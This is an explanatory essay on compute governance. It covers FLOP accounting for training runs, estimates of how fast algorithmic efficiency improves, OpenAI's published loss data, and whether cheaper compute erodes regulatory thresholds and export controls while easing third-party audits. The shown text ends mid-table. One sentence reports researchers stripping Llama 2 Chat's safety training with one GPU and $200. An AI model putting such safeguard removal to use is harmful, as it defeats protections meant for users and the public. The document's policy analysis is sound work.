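# Energy and compute efficiency: who can build and who can audit frontier AI models

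## What compute is and why regulators rely on it

Compute is the computing power that people use to build and run artificial intelligence. The largest AI developers spend billions of dollars a year on it, and governments use it to regulate the technology. Some legal duties apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of compute, and the United States restricts who can buy the best chips. Each year, it takes less compute to produce an AI model of a given ability, and each unit of compute costs less. Both trends may weaken these controls, but they may also help outsiders check what the models can do.

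### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and the developer adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Pre-training has usually required most of the arithmetic in training. Shorter stages afterward, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length.

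Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. But a popular model may have hundreds of millions of users, and its inference can eventually use more computation in total than its training did, as the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The amount of computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The two are easy to mix up, so the same article compares FLOP to the distance a car travels and FLOP/s to its speed.

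AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. No chip sustains its peak speed throughout a real training run, because it spends some time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the run achieves.

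### Counting the operations in a training run

A simple rule gives the training compute of most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token processed in training. On the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on an open-weight coding model (one whose parameters anyone can download), explains that the backward pass takes more because it has to compute gradients, or directions of improvement, for both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. The rule goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

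The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, but it is a small part of the total for a wide model reading fairly short passages.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good worked example because the company published so much about it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. In this "mixture of experts" design, most of the parameters sit in separate blocks, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so only they count toward the compute total. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

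6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The rule gives 222 billion FLOP per token, which is slightly low. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports about 250 billion for passages of 4,096 tokens. Attention plausibly explains most of the gap. The reported figure brings the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An error of about a tenth hardly matters for comparing models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, needs 2,448 billion FLOP per token, nearly ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

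The chip-hours provide a check on the FLOP count. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections to other chips. Those hours equal almost exactly 10^10 chip-seconds, so each chip averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a third of its 16-bit peak. This slightly understates the real speed, because the hours include some later training stages and the FLOP count omits attention. Correcting for both, 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP divided by the 2.664 million hours of pre-training gives 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Zhao and colleagues measured 3.85 × 10^14 on the cluster itself, so the published numbers are consistent.

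Estimates of utilisation can differ widely even for the same training run. Zhao and colleagues report 39% for this one, while the research group Epoch AI got about 23%, mainly because it divided by the chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, the format DeepSeek used for much of the arithmetic. Epoch put that peak at 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, assuming that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800 (a card that plugs into a standard server slot). Anyone who infers a developer's training compute from the number of chips it owns has to guess the utilisation, and the guess can easily be off by a factor of two.

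### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek also published a cost of $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.33 million, extending the model to handle longer texts for $0.24 million, and post-training for $10,000. The company stated that the total excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which it tested designs and data. It also leaves out salaries and overheads.

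Many readers took the figure as the whole cost of building a leading model, and it drew suspicion, but Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated it. Epoch estimated that R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, added perhaps another $1 million of chip time. SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip industry, objected that DeepSeek must have spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. Both the V3 figure and the SemiAnalysis figure could be right, because the first is the rental value of the chips for a single run, while the second covers equipment that DeepSeek used for all its work and could keep using.

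Evidence from other companies gives some idea of what lies between the two. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' total spending on R&D compute with their spending on the final runs of the models they released. The final runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, with wide margins of error. If DeepSeek was similar, the R&D compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. This is only an analogy, but it shows why there is more than one answer to how much a model costs to train. A developer that has to discover what works also pays for its failures, while one that can learn from others' results may, as Denain and Wu note, spend a fraction of that.

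### Two ways for an ability to get cheaper

Setting research aside, the cost of training a model to a given ability is a fraction:

cost of an ability = (FLOP needed) ÷ (FLOP per dollar)

For DeepSeek-V3, the numerator is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The denominator depends on the speed the chips actually reach and their hourly rent. Multiplying 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s by 3,600 seconds and dividing by $2 gives about 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Dividing the numerator by this figure gives the familiar $5.6 million.

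The cost of reaching a given ability is the FLOP needed divided by the FLOP per dollar. Better algorithms, data and training methods reduce the FLOP needed. Faster or cheaper chips, and better use of them, increase the FLOP per dollar. The gains multiply, so if the FLOP needed fall by half while the FLOP per dollar double, the cost drops to a quarter. Dividing by FLOP per joule instead gives the energy needed.

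*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a formal model that separates hardware progress from algorithmic progress. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = f_h(*i*), where f_h represents the state of the hardware. That budget yields a performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a represents the state of the algorithms. Both functions improve over time. The paper cites an image classifier as an example of the combined effect. Training it to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

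In their model, this has two effects. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance, because the investment it requires falls. The *performance effect* is that a fixed investment buys higher performance, so those who were already spending the most move further ahead in capability.

### Why compute became a lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is by far the easiest of these to regulate, because governments can detect it, withhold it and count it, and because few firms make the chips.

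Large-scale training can be detected because the facilities it needs are conspicuous. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking, and needs a large building with a high-capacity power connection. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database of such sites, which the group compiles from satellite images and permits. In one case, Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and confirmed a site by comparing its buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and that observers can't tell what a building's computers are doing just by seeing the building.

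Withholding compute works because a chip is a physical object that only a limited number of people can use at once, and whoever holds it can disconnect everyone else. This doesn't work for a published algorithm, because anyone can copy it freely, and the original owner can still use it but can't take the copies back. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

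Compute is also straightforward to count, unlike the talent of a research team, for which no comparable measure exists. Chips have published speeds, and a developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before starting it, which makes compute a convenient trigger for legal duties. Lawmakers care about what models can do, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Their prediction errors fall fairly regularly as compute increases, though particular abilities can appear abruptly.

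Finally, the supply chain is very narrow. As of 2024, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center GPUs, the main type of AI chip. Several large companies now design AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* attributes the large majority of the world's AI compute to chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Ownership of AI compute has, if anything, become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

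Such rules were also attractive because they would leave many people unaffected. Data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022. Sastry and colleagues wanted controls to apply only at this industrial scale and advised governments to exempt consumer hardware and small users.

### The erosion argument

That advice has a price, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledged it. If controls apply only to large amounts of compute, and the amount that a dangerous ability requires keeps shrinking, then sooner or later the ability slips underneath them. Spelled out, the argument runs:

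1. The compute needed for a given ability falls fast.
2. Compute itself gets cheaper, in money and in energy.
3. So many more actors can reach that ability.
4. Danger depends on a model's absolute ability, not on its distance from the frontier (the most capable models of the day).
5. The levers reach only those who use a lot of compute.

Therefore the levers lose their grip.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that a law covers every training run of that size or more. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, then in two years the ability will take about 10^25 FLOP, and a developer could reach it without hiding anything or breaking the law. The run would also need about a ninth of the chips, or a ninth of the time on the same chips, so there would be less for a satellite to detect and less for an exporter to refuse. In *How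 fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion from improvements that already work on small models. Three of them together let a model of 165 million parameters reach the same prediction error with about 3.5 times less compute. Josephson argued that if significant gains can come at low levels of compute, it is harder to say where a legal threshold should sit, although the largest gains in the past came from innovations that needed a lot of compute to be effective.

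The first two premises concern the numerator and denominator of the cost fraction, and measurement can in principle settle them. The third concerns how prices affect who can take part. It assumes that most actors are kept out by the cost of compute rather than, for example, a shortage of data, skilled staff or knowledge from failed experiments.

Much of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Sastry and colleagues thought that the damage to compute governance depends largely on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter more. Because of the performance effect, the improvements that bring an ability within reach of small developers also give the biggest spenders more capable models, so the most capable models remain with a few developers that regulators can find. Distance from the frontier matters if those models can protect the public against weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues give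 cybersecurity as a hopeful example, since the strongest model might find and fix a software vulnerability before a weaker one can exploit it. In biology, they expect that attackers may have the advantage, in which case a better model elsewhere would give little protection.

The fifth premise holds for controls that count or ration compute. A government can have other rules, and may need them anyway, because some dangerous steps take very little compute. For example, Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

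### The parallel argument about audits

Cheaper compute should also help third-party auditors, who assess a model or its developer and are independent of that developer. Much of the technical work in an audit is giving the model questions or tasks and examining what it does. Running the model this way is inference, which needs only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 74 billion FLOP per token, excluding attention. An auditor who collected 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would therefore use 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a four-millionth of what the training run took. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that has a consumer GPU and costs about $10,000. At that speed, the 10,000 answers would take about six days.

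The trends that let more people build a model of a given ability should also let more people examine one, including those at universities, small non-profits and regulators without their own data centers. This assumes that auditors are mainly short of compute, and that the amount of compute a thorough test needs does not grow as fast as the price of compute falls.

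## How fast the training compute for a given ability falls

The erosion argument assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls fast. Researchers agree that it falls, but their estimates of how fast vary widely. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected the published estimates for pre-training, which ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their margins of error. At 3× a year, achieving the same ability one year later takes a third of the original compute.

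### A curve that moves left

When a developer trains models of several sizes by the same method, a graph of their ability against training compute shows a rising line. Compute is on the horizontal axis and grows tenfold at each step. A better method or better training data moves the line to the left, so every ability takes less compute. If the old method needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP for some test score and the new one needs 10^24, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

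A run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method does as well as a run three times as large with the old one, so its *effective compute* is 3 × 10^24 FLOP:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A model with 100 times the effective compute of an earlier one might come from a training run 100 times as large, from methods 100 times as efficient, or from a tenfold gain in each. The model's score alone isn't enough to tell which.

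This picture holds only if the new line is parallel to the old one. Some innovations help large runs more than small ones, which makes the new line steeper. The gain then depends on the size of the run, so no single number describes it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of efficiency, catch-up progress and progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is how soon after one model reaches a test score another model reaches the same score with less compute. Anyone with release dates, test scores and compute estimates can calculate it.

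Progress at the frontier is how much further the leading developers get because their methods improve. Measuring it requires estimating, for example, how well the methods of 2012 would have done with today's compute. Nobody has done that experiment, so researchers train small models with old methods and extrapolate.

The two rates can differ a lot, because a developer who is catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs and knows from the start that the ability is attainable. The erosion argument depends on the rate of catch-up progress, because it concerns how soon other developers can reach an ability that only the leaders have today.

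### A scaling law with a time term

The usual statistical method comes from image recognition. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt well-known image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the best model of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had that year. Two years later Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to many published results and estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, or fell by about 2.5× a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes both studies and applies the second method to text.

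Their measure of performance is the loss. For each token in a test passage, the model gives a probability to the token that really comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the passage. A probability of 40% gives a loss of 0.92, and 50% gives 0.69, so lower is better. Other researchers had already found that loss depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data in a regular way:

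L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that researchers estimate from data. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the training data grow.

Ho and colleagues added the date. They assumed that a model published in year *Y* performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, compared with a model from a reference year *Y0*:

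N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y0))

Here *n* and *d* are the yearly growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Putting these quantities into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−αn(Y − Y0)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−βd(Y − Y0))

Two models with the same *N* and *D* but different dates now have different predicted losses, and the difference is the estimate of progress. Effective parameters double every (ln 2)/*n* years and effective data every (ln 2)/*d* years. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so the two growth rates add, and effective compute doubles every (ln 2)/(*n* + *d*) years. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

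Ho and colleagues gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, training data and dates, tested on either Wikipedia text or an older collection called the Penn Treebank. For the main fit they kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50. They tried some 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, and people usually quote it as 3. Growth in training compute contributed even more to the improvement over the period than this fall did.

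The equation assumes steady progress that every developer shares. It also fixes the exponents *α* and *β*, so better methods shift the line but don't change its slope. The team tested versions in which the slope could change, and these fitted nearly as well, so the data don't show which version is right. The estimate covers only pre-training, not the later stages of training, which became far more important after 2023.

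### Following the cheapest models

Scher's method measures the rate of catch-up without needing a scaling law. For a chosen level of ability, it keeps only the record-holders, the models that used less training compute than every earlier model that reached it. It then plots the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope is the rate of catch-up.

Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He repeated the exercise at every fifth point on the index, from 5 to 65. These are the results for the nine levels that he counted in his average:

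| Index score | Record-holding models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January 2025 to September 2025 | 26× |
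| 40 | 6 | January 2025 to September 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | February 2025 to September 2025 | 30,000× |

Scher averaged the slopes, giving more weight to the levels he trusted more, and got 57× a year, which he rounded to 60×. The median was 16× a year, but it includes three higher levels, each with only two record-holders, that he gave no weight in the average.

The 30,000× figure greatly raises the average. It comes from six models released within seven months, and extrapolating to a full year exaggerates an already steep slope. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25×. The median hardly depends on it, so 16× is the safer of Scher's two results.

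As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. The pre-trained versions already had very close scores, so the saving didn't come only from teaching the newer model to reason at length. A tenfold fall in that time is about 40× a year, though this estimate comes from a single pair of models.

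### The dispute over Scher's figure

One reader objected that the result came mainly from two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. If such a model is the first to reach a given level of ability, the starting compute figure is too high, and the next competent developer appears to have made an enormous advance. The reader suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

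Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The average fell from 57× to 44×, the median stayed at 16×, and the reader withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result. But the problem is real at particular levels, and Scher gave an example. Grok 3 was the first model to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that it reached the same level with far less compute, a drop too large to come from one week of algorithmic improvement.

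The reader also objected that a method whose results range from 2× to 30,000× can't be reliable. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in the exact number. He estimated overall catch-up at 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, but his main point was that 3× is too low for recent years. The reader accepted that. For the next year's fall from the same starting model, Scher forecast 20× and the reader about 13×.

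Other weaknesses affect both methods to some degree. Developers can tune their models to benchmarks, and test questions can leak into the training data, so newer models may look better than they are in ordinary use. Scher's index also tests how well models use software tools, which hardly any developers trained them to do in 2023. Ho's review argues that benchmark tuning justifies only slightly more doubt about fast progress, because models carry some of their gains over to new tasks.

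Poor data on post-training are a bigger problem. Most compute estimates cover only pre-training. Scher thought post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of the models he studied, but a few, such as Grok 4, used a lot. If developers keep increasing post-training compute, estimates that leave it out will overstate how fast training compute falls. Ho found too little public information to work out a trend.

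Reasoning models do better partly because they write out long chains of thought before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. Scher scored each model at its highest reasoning setting and argued that the extra inference matters little for dangerous uses, because a single task costs so little. In one study he cites, a successful software exploit cost about $24 in model use. The reader replied that the cost of inference does matter for the hardest tasks of commercial value.

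Parker Whitfill's objection applies to statistical fits. Ho had assumed in one of his own papers that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which isn't true. If the developers with the most chips also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the methods' benefit to compute and understates progress in the methods. If developers who are short of chips work hardest on efficiency, the fit overstates that progress. Ho called the objection potentially devastating, and wrote that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his paper's estimate.

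More controlled comparisons give lower rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Ho derives a rate of 2× to 5× a year from that comparison and the scores of other GPT models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold efficiency gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. If the two multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9× a year. But their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP and no post-training, so this estimate excludes any gains that appear only in larger runs or in post-training.

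Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls 10× a year, counting all training including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He added that the guess could change from one day to the next. It is higher than the 3× a year from his 2024 paper with Besiroglu mainly because it covers more kinds of progress.

### What the rates imply

If the training compute for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* every year, a tenfold fall takes 1/log10(*r*) years. The table also shows how the compute would fall for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

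| Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10× | 1 year | 10^23 FLOP |
| 60× | about 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP |

If the compute required falls 3× a year, then after three years the ability would take about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 did, and the chips for that run cost under $6 million to rent. At 10× a year, it would take a thirty-seventh as much, or roughly $150,000 at the same price per FLOP. At 60× a year, it would cost about $700, which is hard to believe and suggests that a rate measured over a few months in 2025 can't simply continue for years.

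The first premise holds even at the bottom of Ho's range, where the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a little over three years. How much time a regulator would have remains uncertain. If a law took two years to pass, the compute needed would fall fourfold in that time at a rate of 2× a year, or a hundredfold at 10× a year.

### OpenAI's loss data

All of these estimates depend on outsiders' guesses about how developers trained their models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released some of the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It reports the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. More recent models score below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce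 major results in mathematics.

Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier pace, falling from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years, until about 2030.

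Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of the progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3.

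The sudden change could simply be the result of OpenAI fixing its pre-training. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years before it fixed its problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud arrived almost exactly when the METR line bends. By then OpenAI would also have had much more compute than it had used in any single pre-training run, so it could quickly follow with several larger runs. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for another very large run.

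On this account, the steep line after February 2026 partly reflects OpenAI catching up to where it would have been anyway, and the pace should slow once the backlog is gone. gw did not claim to have proved this, but called it the explanation that others have to beat. Pachocki, by contrast, wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. In that case the pace could stay high or increase. The few models released since February are consistent with either view.

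The measurement might also partly explain the shape of the curve, as Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, too early to explain a bend in 2026, but losses per token before and after it aren't comparable without a correction, and it is unclear whether OpenAI made one.

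Another concern is that newer models train on more code, which would raise their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and other material, and got similar results on all three. That makes the choice of code less worrying, although OpenAI's training data may differ from that of open-weight developers.

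### Why other measures show no such break

METR researchers saw no break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or in a second index, MCI, that matched the apparent sudden improvement in OpenAI's models. In a short note on December 5, 2026, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A test score depends on both the pre-trained model and what the finished model gains by reasoning at length, while loss reflects only the pre-trained model, so the two can diverge. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its usual reports.

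The two measures also diverged in the opposite direction in 2024. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures of ability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was barely moving. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by another pseudonymous writer, argues that this was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. In each case, the yearly gain on the ECI roughly doubled once. A single technique that reached the two companies at different times would produce that pattern, even without a general speed-up in research.

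Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he praised loss as a research tool but stressed that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and developers reward its successes. That stage can have a large effect: OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but ability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137, according to a summary of Kaplan's figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

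An efficiency estimate that uses only loss, like that of Ho and colleagues, misses a good part of recent progress, and Ivanov's data give a rough idea of how much. Among his open-weight models, which date from January 2025 to July 2026, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the gain came from something other than better pre-training. Some of the 6.9 points came from post-training and longer reasoning, which use compute of their own, so the figure doesn't show how much efficiency improved.

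### Better methods or larger runs

OpenAI's figures show that its pre-trained models improved much faster in 2026, at least at predicting code, but they don't show that training became more efficient. OpenAI plotted the losses against dates and published no compute totals, so a lower loss could come from a larger run, better methods or both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. On that plot, a loss well below the earlier models' trend line would be evidence of better methods, whereas a loss further along the line would reflect only more compute.

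The difference matters for the erosion argument. If OpenAI reached 0.76 by making its runs much larger, anyone who wanted to match it that year would have needed a similarly large cluster, which satellites can spot and export rules can affect. If it used better methods, anyone who learned them could have matched it with a smaller cluster. gw's account includes both, with two years of research improvements followed by a series of larger runs.

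Even with the compute totals, the data would describe only one developer at the frontier. To measure catch-up, researchers would need to know when another developer first matched GPT-4's loss of 0.91 on the same test, and how much compute that took. They can't find this out now because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. Outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses fall, but not the losses themselves.

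## Where the efficiency gains come from

Anyone can copy a better training method once a developer publishes it. But some methods save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one, so most of their benefit goes to developers who already have big clusters. The erosion argument is about developers without big clusters, so it depends on gains they can use with limited resources.

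*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to trace past gains to particular innovations. It starts from the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

### Removing innovations one at a time

An ablation experiment removes one component from a system, or swaps in an older version, to see how much worse the system gets. Gundlach's team did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Almost all current language models are transformers. For each older component, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

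No single change gave a large efficiency gain. Moving the step that rescales the network's internal signals gave 1.87×, and a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave about the same. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) gave 1.17×. Changing the schedule for training step size gave less than 1.05×.

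Even these figures overstate the progress. The separate gains from four components multiply to about 3.5×, but when the team reverted all four at once, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old-fashioned one. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates each part's contribution.

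Moving from the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design before the transformer, to a modern transformer improved efficiency by 6.3× at this scale. For innovations they did not test, the team took rough figures from other papers: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 60×, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

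### A gain that grows with the size of the run

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The team trained both designs at eight sizes. To reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. To reach a loss of 4.4, it needed 26 times as much. (A revised version of the paper has the advantage rising from 7.9× to 29×.)

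The pattern follows from the slopes of the two scaling curves. If *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, the rest falls as a power of the training compute *C*:

L − E = k / C^a

Suppose an old and a new design need C_old and C_new to reach the same loss. Setting their losses equal gives

C_old / C_new = constant × C_new^(a_new/a_old − 1)

If the two designs have the same exponent *a*, the power on the right is zero, and the new design saves the same share of compute in every run. If the new design has the larger exponent, it saves a larger share in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year when compute grows 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the advantage slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

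The modern and old-fashioned transformers had almost the same scaling exponent, so the many small improvements since 2017 seem to help small and large runs about equally.

### Balancing the model against the data

The other big scale-dependent gain came from a change in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the same budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes making this choice as the core purpose of scaling laws.

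In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model Hoffmann's team trained with it. With 100 times the compute, a developer who follows the rule trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

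The loss equation in the previous section shows why the balance between model size and training data matters. A larger model shrinks the term A/N^α but leaves B/D^β, the term for limited data, unchanged. A developer who keeps enlarging the model while adding little text therefore needs more and more compute for each further reduction in loss. Kaplan's team had extrapolated from small models and left some parameters out of their count.

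The two rules give similar results at the sizes tested, and the older rule is noticeably less efficient only in much larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the newer rule improves efficiency by 3.7× for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and by nearly 10× at 2 × 10^23. The newer rule is public and free to adopt, but it gives almost no benefit to a developer who trains only small models.

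### How much the extrapolation can bear

The team then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a frontier run in 2023:

| Source of the gain | First version | Revised version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 725× | 352× |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 2.6× |
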